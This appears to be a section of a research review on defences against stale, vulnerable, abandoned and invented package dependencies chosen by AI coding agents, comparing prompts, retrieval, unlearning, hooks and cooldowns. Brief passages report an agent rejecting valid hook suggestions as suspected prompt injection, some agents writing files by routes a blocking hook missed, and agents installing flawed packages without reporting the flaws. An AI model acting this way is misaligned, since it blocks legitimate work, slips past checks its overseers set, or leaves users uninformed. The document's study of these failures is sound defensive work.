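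Wang and colleagues reran the PinTrace questions with three different additions to the inline prompt. The first was a sentence telling the model to avoid versions with known CVEs. The second was a list of version numbers the researchers had looked up beforehand, giving each library's newest release without a CVE or, if every release had one, the release with the fewest. The third was the same list plus documentation, namely the 20 function signatures (a function's name and the inputs it takes) that best matched the words of the question.

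The table gives the share of library versions with a known CVE, in percent.

| Model | No addition | Instruction | Version list | Version list and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.5 | 38.4 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.6 | 46.6 | 12.0 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1 | 42.8 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 32.9 | 32.2 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| Average of all ten models | 40.3 | 40.6 | 16.1 | 16.4 |

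The instruction made no difference on average. Six models improved by at most 2.1 points and four got worse. Sonnet 4.6 got worse by 8 points, and its share of tasks with a vulnerable version rose from 50.5% to 54.8%. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this result. Each model answered each question only once, so some of the rise may be chance, but 8 points is a large change for a model that made more than 2,800 library references in the original run.

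The instruction did change which versions the models named. On BigCodeBench, the share of Sonnet's answers that installed and passed the type checker rose from 16% to 38%, and Kimi-K2.5's rose from 33% to 60%. The models probably moved to newer releases, which work better on a current version of Python but had known flaws about as often. The study's late advisories may partly explain the similar rate of flaws, since moving from Flask 2.3.3 to 3.1.2 did not count as an improvement.

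Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to models' inability to match version numbers with advisories. When the researchers reported the problem to OpenAI, its support staff replied that there was "no built-in CVE check when suggesting versions".

The version list helped every model, and it also made far more of the code run for nine of the ten. Those nine passed the BigCodeBench tests in 6% to 18% of tasks without the list and 32% to 52% with it. GPT-5.4, which already named versions that mostly installed, fell from 48.6% to 46.7%.

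Some vulnerable versions remained. For 8.67% of the libraries, the researchers found no release without a CVE, so even their recommended version counted as vulnerable. Wang and colleagues infer that models also used libraries that were not on the list and chose those versions themselves, because the share of vulnerable versions stayed above 8.67% for all ten models. The inference is weak for GPT-5.4, because its 10.0% counts every use of a library, while the 8.67% counts each library once. A few popular libraries without a clean release could account for the whole difference.

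Django and Flask were probably among them, because the study's list of releases was outdated. If so, a developer who looked up the versions at the end of February 2026 would have done better than the trial suggests.

Adding documentation to the list had little effect on the test pass rate, which changed by between −4.0 points (Sonnet 4.6) and +1.9 points. The researchers suggest that the search often found the wrong functions because a question describes what the programmer wants, not which functions the code will call. Documentation for one version may also conflict with what the model learned about another.

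### Asking for the latest release

Developers can put standing instructions for an agent in a file that it reads at the start of each task. A guide by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) contains sample text for such files, including instructions to "prefer the latest stable release" and to avoid dependencies that may be malicious or hallucinated. OpenSSF says its advice rests on expert opinion and the literature, and it asks readers to experiment.

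PinTrace did not test a prompt asking for the latest release, but the result for safe versions gives little reason to expect such a prompt to help much if the model has no tools. Without them, the model can offer only the latest release it remembers. The request not to add hallucinated packages has the same weakness, because a model that knew the name was invented would presumably not have written it.

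Another line in the guide, which tells the assistant to specify exact versions or ranges, could even do harm. In PinTrace, 37% to 56% of tasks had a vulnerable version when the prompt led models to give version numbers, compared with 22% to 44% when they wrote a manifest and mostly left the numbers out. The guide also suggests that the assistant "run or simulate" security scanners. Running a scanner adds information, but a simulated scan relies on the same model memory that produced the version.

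The guide's most useful advice may be to install libraries with the language's official package manager, since the command can then take the version from the registry. For GitHub Actions, the guide recommends the latest version, locked to a specific commit by its hash, a long string of letters and digits. An agent is unlikely to remember the right hash, so this instruction might make it look up the release. Neither agent in the KTH experiment did so without YUL. Repeating the 30 GitHub Actions runs with that line in the prompt would be an easy way to test this.

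### Retrieval, self-checks and fine-tuning against invented names

Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies for invented names on two open models, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B.

The first was retrieval, which means searching a collection of documents and adding the best matches to the prompt. The researchers took the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages and had a model write questions that each package could help answer. This gave them 65,000 statements of the form "Package x could answer questions about y". For each task, a program found the five statements closest in meaning to the prompt and added them to it.

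For the self-check, the researchers asked the model whether each package it had named was valid. If it answered no, they had it answer the original question again without that package, up to five times. For fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, they used 560,000 of the models' earlier answers after removing the invented package names.

| Share of names invented (%) | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
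|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 16.14 | 26.28 |
| Retrieval | 12.24 | 13.40 |
| Self-check | 13.04 | 25.51 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66 | 10.27 |
| All three | 2.40 | 9.32 |

Fine-tuning worked best, but it made the models worse at programming. On HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems, DeepSeek Coder's score fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. This may be because the training examples paired code or a task with a list of packages, so the models were trained to write lists. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* that fine-tuning can fit a model too closely to one output format.

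The self-check barely helped CodeLlama, which classified most package names as valid. DeepSeek Coder was better at recognising names it had made up. According to *Names Can Hurt*, a checker similar to the model that wrote the name tends to make the same mistakes.

### Seven defences on small models

Djire and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in August 2026, with the eight small open models and four languages described earlier. They tested retrieval, a self-check of up to five rounds, and five ways of changing how the model selects words. Each defence used the same configuration for every model, and each result is the mean of three runs.

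A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally drawing it at random according to the probabilities it gives to the candidates. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Contrastive decoding favours tokens to which the model gives a higher probability than a smaller, weaker model does. DoLa similarly compares the late and early layers of a single model, and ALCD does so only for some tokens. In nudging, a second model supplies the next token whenever the first gives no token a high probability.

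These figures are the percentage of suggested names that were invented. Each is an unweighted average of Djire and colleagues' results across the eight models.

| Defence | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 23.4 | 35.1 | 38.2 | 29.7 |
| Retrieval | 11.5 | 36.1 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 18.1 |
| Self-check | 19.0 | 18.1 | 31.9 | 33.4 | 25.6 |
| Greedy decoding | 19.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 | 34.7 | 25.6 |
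| Nudging | 18.9 | 18.5 | 33.0 | 35.7 | 26.5 |
| Contrastive decoding | 24.4 | 24.8 | 33.5 | 36.5 | 29.8 |
| ALCD | 27.6 | 29.3 | 39.3 | 39.0 | 33.8 |
| DoLa | 32.3 | 35.0 | 46.5 | 38.1 | 38.0 |

Retrieval was best by a wide margin except in JavaScript, where it raised the rate for seven of the eight models. Gemma-1b's rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. Djire and colleagues suspect their npm search index or its settings but did not find the cause. A fault in one index would be weak evidence against retrieval in general, but it would show that retrieval with a bad index can be worse than no retrieval.

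The paper is inconsistent about how often retrieval helped. The abstract says it reduced the rate in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language, while the main text says it had the lowest rate of all methods in 19. The detailed results confirm the 19. They also show that retrieval lowered the rate in 24 combinations compared with no defence, so the abstract's 18 is wrong or counts something else. The other eight were seven in JavaScript and Mistral-7b in Rust, where the rate rose from 18.6% to 20.8%.

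The averages hide large differences between models. Nudging looks mediocre overall because it made the two DeepSeek models much worse. On the other six, it cut the average from 29.3% to 17.1%, about as much as retrieval did (17.3%). However, excluding the models on which a method failed makes the method look better, and a developer couldn't have known beforehand which models those would be.

### Whether the suggestions stay useful

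A defence could lower the rate of invented names by making the model suggest only a few safe packages that don't help with the task. To detect this, Djire and colleagues introduced a score called package utility. They had written each task from the description of a real package. For each task, they built a reference set $R$ from that package and the packages with the most similar descriptions. If a model suggests the set of packages $G$, then

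$$P = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|G|} \qquad Q = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|R|} \qquad \text{utility} = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

$P$ is the share of suggestions that are in the reference set, and $Q$ is the share of the reference set that the model suggested. If the set has five packages and the model suggests three names, two of them in the set, then $P$ is 2/3, $Q$ is 2/5, and the utility is 0.5. An empty answer scores zero.

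The scores were low and depended on the size of the reference set. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average was 15.5 when the set held only the original package and 4.3 when it held ten. A model that suggests one good package for a task can't do well against a list of ten. Similar descriptions are also only a rough guide to whether a package would do the job. Another version of the score used the packages the same model chose when it wrote code for the task as the reference set, so it partly measures the model's consistency.

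Greedy decoding had the highest utility with every reference set, and Djire and colleagues consider it the best compromise. They apparently did not calculate utility for retrieval, although it reduced the rate of invented names the most.

They also did not test retrieval when the models wrote complete programs, because their setup changed only the list of suggested packages. The self-check worked less well when models wrote programs than when they listed packages. Models that used it named more real packages but also more invented ones. Some of the decoding methods damaged the code itself. With nudging, 29% of DeepSeek-6.7b's Rust programs had syntax errors, while ordinary and greedy decoding produced almost none in most models.

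### Prompts that contain an invented name

Djire and colleagues then wrote prompts that told the model to install and use a nonexistent package. They took the package names from earlier model output. An agent can receive such an instruction even when the user means no harm, as with the skill files that spread an invented npm command.

With no defence, the average rate over the 32 combinations rose from 29.7% to 73.2%. Retrieval reduced it to 59.3% and the self-check to 59.9%, so both helped less than retrieval had with ordinary prompts. Retrieval or the self-check had the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations. The self-check worked best on Gemma-4b, Llama-8b and Mistral-7b, where it cut the average from 70.9% to 44.0%, but it made DeepSeek-6.7b slightly worse. The decoding methods were unreliable because they give the model no new information about whether the package exists, and the prompt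 itself makes the false name more likely.

### Editing and unlearning

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced coding ability so much that later work has tried to change less of the model. Liu and colleagues' method, BOUND, finds the parts of the network that matter most when the model favours an invented name over a real one, and attaches small trainable additions only to those parts. The additions take up 731 KB on average, roughly 1/20,000 the size of a fully fine-tuned model. Training raises the probability of real names, lowers that of invented ones, and penalises other changes.

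In three open models, BOUND cut the rate of invented package names by 65.4% when the models listed packages for new prompts, 34.0% when they recommended install commands, and only 12.8% when they wrote code. Most of the improvement therefore did not carry over to the work an agent does.

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, present adaptive unlearning, which trains a model on its own mistakes. The procedure repeats these steps:

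1. The model answers a set of prompts that tend to draw out invented names.
2. A program checks each package name against a saved list of PyPI packages and marks every token in the answer as part of a real name, part of an invented name, or neither.
3. The model trains on the marked answers for several passes before it generates new ones.
4. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it so that training doesn't merely fix one phrasing.

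Training reduces the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} + 1.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{invented}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}$$

The first term falls as the model gives real names a higher probability, and the second falls as it gives invented names a lower one. The last term keeps the rest of the answer close to what the model wrote before. An early version without this term badly damaged the model's coding.

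The researchers tested the method on two DeepSeek Coder models. In the smaller one, with 7 billion parameters, the rate of invented names fell from 21.2% to 2.6%, and the average score on four sets of coding problems rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. In the 16-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the average coding score also fell, from 77.4% to 73.2%. Training the smaller model with either of the objective's two main parts alone left its rate of invented names at about 12%.

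The test was easier than these figures suggest. The researchers trained the models on 20 prompts and tested them on 40, which ChatGPT had written as two variants of each training prompt. The test therefore used new wording for tasks already covered in training. Nobody has shown that the gain extends to tasks that need other packages.

The change was also less precise than the word "surgical" in the paper's title suggests. The researchers measured how far training moved the model's output probabilities for different kinds of request. On the smaller model, the shift was 1.42 for package questions and 0.08 for code, but 0.99 for general instructions. The coding tests would not show how the model's responses to general instructions changed.

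An attacker could exploit this method by registering an invented name before the researchers save their list of packages. The program would then mark the name as real, and training would make the model more likely to suggest it. The researchers call this oracle poisoning and note that the procedure would not detect it. They recommend auditing the saved list before using it. Fine-tuning on answers filtered against the registry has the same problem. A retrieval collection limited to long-established, popular packages would be harder to poison but would leave out good new ones.

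*PackMonitor* (2026) argues that retrieval, self-checks and fine-tuning reduce invented package names but don't eliminate them, and proposes monitoring the model as it writes. That could guarantee that a package exists, but not that it is safe, because attackers can publish packages too.

### Which results should hold for frontier agents

PinTrace's version list is the result most likely to carry over to newer models. PinTrace is the only trial here that included leading commercial models, and the list helped some of the strongest ones most. With the list, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro ended at 10% to 13% vulnerable versions, and the other six models at 15% to 22%. Newer models should use a current version number at least as readily when they have one. An agent can get that number with a package manager command, although the command returns the latest release,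 which is not necessarily safe.

The plain instruction should also fail with any other model that has no tools, because its training data can't include advisories published later. An agent with a terminal might run a vulnerability scanner in response to the same instruction, but Wang and colleagues did not test agents and make no claims about them. A developer who wants the scan would do better to ask for it by name or have the harness run it with a hook.

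The results of the trials on invented package names transfer poorly to newer models. The trials used models with 1 to 16 billion parameters, which invented names several times as often as the newer models that Churilov tested. Retrieval presumably helps a small model mostly by supplying information about packages it didn't learn about in training. A large model has learned about more packages, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to fix.

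Self-checks can also raise many false alarms when mistakes are rare. In the 2024 test by Spracklen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo was right about 89% of the time when asked whether package names it had given were valid. Suppose it is equally accurate on real and invented names, and 40 of every 1,000 names are invented. It would catch about 36 of the 40 invented names but also reject about 106 real ones, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be false. An agent can avoid this by looking each name up, which takes one command.

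Only the developer can retrain a closed model, and the published tests of fine-tuning, editing and unlearning used models much smaller than frontier models. The adaptive unlearning team says that full fine-tuning at frontier scale exceeded its budget. It is unknown whether a large model would lose as much coding ability as the 2024 models did, or almost none.

None of these methods would keep nose out of a project. It is a real package, so training against the registry would reinforce its name, and a list of popular packages could well include it. PinTrace's rule would put nose 1.3.7 on a list of recommended versions, because that release has no known CVE.

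## Trials of checks outside the model

A model can write the wrong version of a dependency even when the right one is in its prompt. Programs outside the model can check what the agent wrote against a registry or an advisory database, and some can reject it. These checks can run in the harness, the package manager or the registry, or in the repository after a developer pushes the change.

### YUL's rules

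YUL, the tool from the KTH experiment, is a hook. The harness runs it at a fixed point of the agent's loop, and it can block the agent's next action. Sharma and colleagues describe six steps:

1. A developer gives the agent a task, and the agent starts to write a package into a manifest.
2. YUL intercepts the text before it reaches the disk.
3. YUL looks up the latest stable release of each package in the registry.
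4. If a dependency is stale or doesn't exist, YUL blocks the write and tells the agent what to change.
5. The agent tries again.
6. YUL lets the write through once every dependency passes.

YUL blocks an exact pin unless it names the latest release, so it rejects `numpy==1.26.4` and suggests 2.5.4. It blocks a range that leaves out the latest release, such as `pandas<3`, and suggests `>=3.0.6,<4.0.0`. It also blocks a name that is missing from the registry, such as `numpyfast`, and tells the agent to use a real package.

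YUL applies the same rules to versions in package manager commands. It allows `npm install react` because that command fetches the latest release.

### The trial

Sharma and colleagues repeated their 60 tasks with YUL installed, again three times per agent. The agents' first attempts were stale about as often as before. The table shows how many of the stale runs ended on the latest release after YUL's corrections.

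| Ecosystem | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 29 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| Maven | 5 of 6 | 22 of 22 |
| Cargo | 3 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Go | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| PyPI and npm | No stale runs | No stale runs |
| All | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

With YUL, about 2% of valid Opus runs and 1% of valid DeepSeek runs ended with a stale version, compared with 29% and 39% without it. Of the 91 corrections, 56 were in GitHub Actions, where YUL replaces a tag such as `actions/checkout@v4` with the hash of a specific commit. An attacker can't point a hash at different code, but the workflow also gets no more fixes to that action until somebody updates the hash.

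Two of Opus's three failures came from Rust projects in which the agent declared an old version in a section of Cargo.toml that applies only to one type of machine. YUL doesn't read that section. Manifests that are programs are even harder for YUL to read. In one run, DeepSeek added a package with the Python line `TEST_REQUIRES.append("mock")`, which YUL can't interpret without running the code.

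In Opus's third failure, the agent kept an old version on purpose for compatibility. The corrected runs may include more cases like this. Without YUL, both agents had a good reason to pin an old release of golang.org/x/tools. With YUL, all three stale Go runs ended on the latest release, and Sharma and colleagues count them as successes. If those runs came from the same task, YUL overrode a sensible decision. The paper doesn't report whether the finished projects worked.

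DeepSeek failed twice because it rejected YUL's suggestions, which were for releases newer than its training data. In 9 of its 30 GitHub Actions runs, it treated the suggestion as a possible prompt injection (text planted by an attacker to manipulate the model). It sometimes checked the suggestion against GitHub and accepted it, but in one run it wrote that "v7 doesn't exist".

This suspicion never appeared in Opus's output. Claude Code labels YUL's message as coming from a hook, and its system prompt has an instruction to treat such messages as if the user had written them. OpenCode returns the same text as an error from the file-writing tool, without identifying its source. A clearer label might fix the problem for DeepSeek too, but nobody has tested that.

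It isn't clear how some of these runs ended on a stale version, since YUL checks every retry. The agent may have changed the file by a route that YUL doesn't watch. Sharma and colleagues say YUL guarantees that no stale dependency reaches the disk, but the five exceptions in 96 stale runs contradict that claim.

YUL's check for invented package names has had much less testing. In one demonstration, which doesn't show how often the check works, the researchers asked Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up, and YUL blocked the edit.

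The trial also provides little evidence about old projects. If YUL requires every dependency in a manifest to pass, an agent adding one package to a neglected project has to upgrade all the others first. That could be a lot of work, since the best agent in DEPBENCH finished about half of the upgrade tasks.

### When the latest release is the wrong one

YUL would stop numpy and numpyfast, two of the four faulty lines in the invented manifest at the start. It would accept the other two, the vulnerable ecdsa and the abandoned nose, because both lines allow the latest release.

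YUL also rejects old versions that are safe. Django's maintainers fix security flaws in several major versions at once, so a project can stay on an older branch and still be fully patched. YUL would reject a pin on the newest 5.2 release along with one on a release from 2023.

The most serious objection is that a new release can be malicious. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two versions of axios, a very popular JavaScript library, from its lead maintainer's npm account. Both versions installed a program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. If an agent had specified an older, clean version of axios while those releases were online, YUL would have sent it a message to upgrade.

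### Cooldowns

A cooldown relies on malicious releases usually being removed quickly. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks on npm and PyPI packages between 2018 and 2026 in which somebody published malware with a maintainer's stolen credentials. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the removal time is known, at most 2.5 days. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day one would have kept out all but one, whose removal time is unknown.

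These are well-known attacks, so they probably overstate how fast the registries remove malware in general. Santos-Grueiro also collected 4,229 malicious versions of existing npm packages from GitHub's advisory database. For 76% of them, an advisory appeared within a day of release, and for 83% within a week. Advisories tend to come after removal, so the true removal times are often shorter. Even so, a noticeable minority may still be available after a week.

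Packages that nobody watches are probably overrepresented in that minority. A one-week cooldown wouldn't have helped the users of event-stream or mailparser, for example. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, a short wait also does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers and compromised build systems.

How much a cooldown helps also depends on how often a project installs new releases. If attackers hijack a package once in a year and the malware stays up for 3.1 hours, an agent that adds the package at a random moment that year has about a 1 in 2,800 chance of getting the malicious release. A bot that installs every release as it appears will almost certainly get it. But even a small chance per installation adds up across a popular package. When attackers hijacked the Python library litellm in 2026, the malicious versions got more than 119,000 downloads in under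 three hours.

Waiting to install a new release usually does little harm, because the typical dependency is already months out of date. Waiting is riskier when the release fixes a flaw that attackers already know about. According to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), since July 2026 Dependabot has by default waited three days before proposing an ordinary new release, but it still proposes security fixes immediately.

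Few projects had chosen a cooldown before it became the default. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Of these, 135 (9%) adopted a cooldown between July 2025, when the setting became available, and April 2026. The most common delay was seven days. Security played a part in 83 of the 92 adoptions with a known motive, and in 43 of these the maintainers were responding to a warning from an automatic checking tool. No project dropped the feature altogether. The study measured only adoption, so it can't show whether any of these projects avoided an attack.

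YUL and a cooldown can conflict. The package manager pnpm, an alternative to npm, has a one-day cooldown by default, but it installs a version less than a day old if nothing older fits the declaration. Suppose YUL makes an agent change a pin to a release that is an hour old. pnpm's default would allow it, because no other release fits the new pin. If the developer has set a strict cooldown, pnpm will block the only version that YUL accepts, so the agent can't satisfy both.

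A better rule would require the newest release that is at least a few days old, with an exception for security fixes. That would be a small change to a tool like YUL, but nobody has tested it.

pnpm also has an optional check on how each release came to be published. If a package's earlier releases carried a signed record of the automated build that made them and a new one doesn't, pnpm refuses it. Santos-Grueiro tried this on the latest versions of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages, and 16 failed to install. In 14 of those cases the culprit was version 6.3.1 of semver, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for people on an older major version. Meanwhile, the check flagged only 17 of the 41 malicious releases, and the attackers could have got 15 of those through by adding a record of their own. A one-day cooldown did better on the same attacks, and it doesn't block old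 security fixes.

### Checks on install commands

An advisory check would catch the ecdsa line that YUL accepts. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) first tested what agents do without such a check. They created ten projects, each pinning a different widely used package to a version with published flaws, and asked nine combinations of model and harness to set each project up. The agent installed the flawed version in all 270 runs. Opus 4.8 mentioned the flaw afterwards in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. The other seven combinations never mentioned it.

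An agent told to install a project's dependencies should at least report known vulnerabilities in them, even if it arguably should install the versions in the file. npm looks up advisories after each installation and prints what it finds, but agents don't always pass the warning on. When Bagmar and Saraf had two models install 20 vulnerable versions of npm packages, Opus 4.8 passed on the warning every time and GPT-5.5 did so once.

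They then wrote a hook for Claude Code that reads each `pip install` command before it runs. It blocks the command if it finds a misspelled or missing package name, a very new package, an untrusted download source or a version with an advisory in OSV. The hook caught 10 of the 11 kinds of attack they had prepared. The one it missed was an error message that told the agent to install a real but unrelated package, and every model refused to do that on its own.

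The researchers built the hook to catch these scenarios, so its result of ten out of eleven is not a detection rate for real attacks. The hook reads only the install command, so it misses commands such as `uv sync`, which install from a file and name no package. False alarms seem rare for the checks on names and sources, which flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages, including tomli, whose name is one letter longer than toml.

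Bagmar and Saraf didn't measure false alarms for the advisory check, which might be the more annoying part. For example, the hook would presumably refuse every release of ecdsa, even for a program that only verifies signatures.

A specific instruction can have a similar effect on an agent. When Bagmar and Saraf told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check every pinned version against known CVEs, it refused to install a vulnerable release of urllib3 in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 without the instruction. A similar instruction didn't help the same model in the PinTrace trial. Recognising a bad version in a file may be easier than recalling a good one. But the urllib3 test used only one release of one package, and the model may have known its flaws from training.

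Some commercial tools, such as Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain, block packages that appear in a malware database. Sharma and colleagues note that these tools accept any stale release that the database doesn't list. The tools could stop a malicious package published under an invented name, but only after somebody has found the malware.

### Update bots and scans of pull requests

Bots work later, once the change is in the repository. Tanaka and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Mirhosseini and Parnin, which found that projects with automated pull requests updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without them. Maintainers merged only about a third of those pull requests. Maintainers surveyed for the study worried mainly about breaking changes and the effort of migrating. This comparison may overstate the bots' effect, because maintainers who install one probably already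 care more about updates.

In the popular repositories that Tanaka and colleagues studied, Dependabot opened 95,516 pull requests for version updates in ten months, about 65 per repository. In a typical repository, the median wait for those that maintainers merged was less than a day. A stale version that an agent adds to such a project could therefore be replaced quickly. Sharma and colleagues object that by then the agent has already built and run the project with the old version. That matters most if the version is malicious or the agent writes a lot of code that depends on it.

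Bots also propose security fixes, and Tanaka and colleagues cite research showing that maintainers leave a significant portion of those unmerged as well.

A scan could instead flag a vulnerable version before anyone merges the pull request that adds it. In the Purdue data, it would have flagged about one in 41 of the agents' choices, few enough for a person to review. Nobody seems to have tested such a scan on agents' pull requests and recorded how the agents or maintainers responded.

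### Invented names that already exist

Looking up a package name catches an invented one like numpyfast only until somebody registers it. Registries can make such names harder to register. PyPI, for example, prohibits some names and treats some different spellings as the same name. By Churilov's counts, these rules blocked more than 60% of the names that all five models had invented, leaving 41 open to registration.

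npm's empty placeholders for removed malware are harmless, but they exist, so a tool that only checks for existence will accept them and the program will fail later.

*Names Can Hurt* describes a two-layer detector designed for small models that developers run on their own computers. The first layer looks up the package's name on PyPI. If the name exists, the second layer estimates from the name and the package's metadata whether it is a real project. When the detector flags a package, the model tries again with more random word choices, and after two failures a larger model takes over.

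The researchers tested this on 300 prompts, with Llama 3.1 8B as the small model and Llama 3.3 70B as the larger one. The final output had no flagged packages in 228 cases (76%). Of these, 186 came from the small model's first attempt, 28 from the retry and 14 from the larger model. The larger model failed on most of the prompts it received, probably because the two models come from the same family and often invent the same names. About a third of the prompts were designed to provoke invented names, so the failure rate in ordinary work would be lower. On several groups of routine tasks, the small model failed on 0% to 10% of prompts.

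Across all runs, the detector raised 179 flags, and in 90 of these the package already existed on PyPI. The researchers describe these packages as squats or low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, and conclude that checking whether a package exists would catch only the other half.

The conclusion is right, but the figure of one half is probably too high. The name `pil` accounts for 36 of the 90 flags, and `faiss` for 10. Correct programs import both names, but the packages are called Pillow and faiss-cpu or faiss-gpu. The detector reads import statements as well as install commands. It has a table that translates import names into package names, but it uses the table only when PyPI has no package with the import name, so that an attacker can't register that name and pass as the real project. PyPI has a package called `pil`, so the detector never translates it.

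Another eight flags, for tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage, have the same problem. If all 54 of these came from correct import statements, 36 of the remaining 125 flags (29%) were for packages that exist. The researchers haven't checked how many of those 36 are squats, and one of the names belongs to a Mozilla project. `pil` is still dangerous, because a developer or agent that turns the import into `pip install pil` gets the wrong package.

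In the second layer, a rule that flags any package with no listed maintainers and no GitHub link did as well as the trained machine-learning classifier. However, the test sets contained only 2 to 12 invented names per model. An attacker could get past the rule by adding a GitHub link. The researchers also warn that the detector wrongly flags new, legitimate packages for months.

### Checks on maintenance

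The table sets each check against the four faults. A dash means that the check doesn't look for the fault.

| Check | Stale | Vulnerable | Abandoned | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YUL | Tested, 91 of 96 runs corrected | – | – | Tested once |
| Bagmar and Saraf's hook | – | Tested on prepared attacks | – | Tested on misspellings, untested on invented names |
| Malware databases | – | – | – | Untested |
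| Cooldowns | – | – | – | Untested, and could stop only newly registered names |
| Update bots | Tested on people's projects | Tested on people's projects | – | – |
| Advisory scans of pull requests | – | Untested on agents' work | – | – |
| Registry name rules | – | – | – | Tested, 41 names left open |
| Two-layer detector | – | – | – | Tested on small models |
| npm's deprecation warning | – | – | Untested with agents | – |

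Almost no trials cover abandoned packages. Sharma and colleagues list rejecting end-of-life packages as future work. According to its paper, the two-layer detector would miss a package whose maintainers leave, or whose ownership quietly changes, after the detector is trained. npm's deprecation warning might help, but GPT-5.5 did not mention npm's security warnings, which suggests that some agents would ignore the deprecation warning too.

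A hook could read the same information and block the package, but few maintainers announce that they have stopped maintaining a package. Based on Zhong and colleagues' counts, a hook that relied on these notices would miss about 91% of PyPI's inactive packages, and it might miss nose too.

The hook could instead block any package that has been inactive for a long time. That would catch nose, but also small packages that are finished and work. If the developers who answered Zhong and colleagues' survey are typical, nearly half of the blocks would be mistakes. A more sensible hook would show the agent the last release date and stop it only once, so that the agent has to pick another package or give the user a reason for keeping this one.
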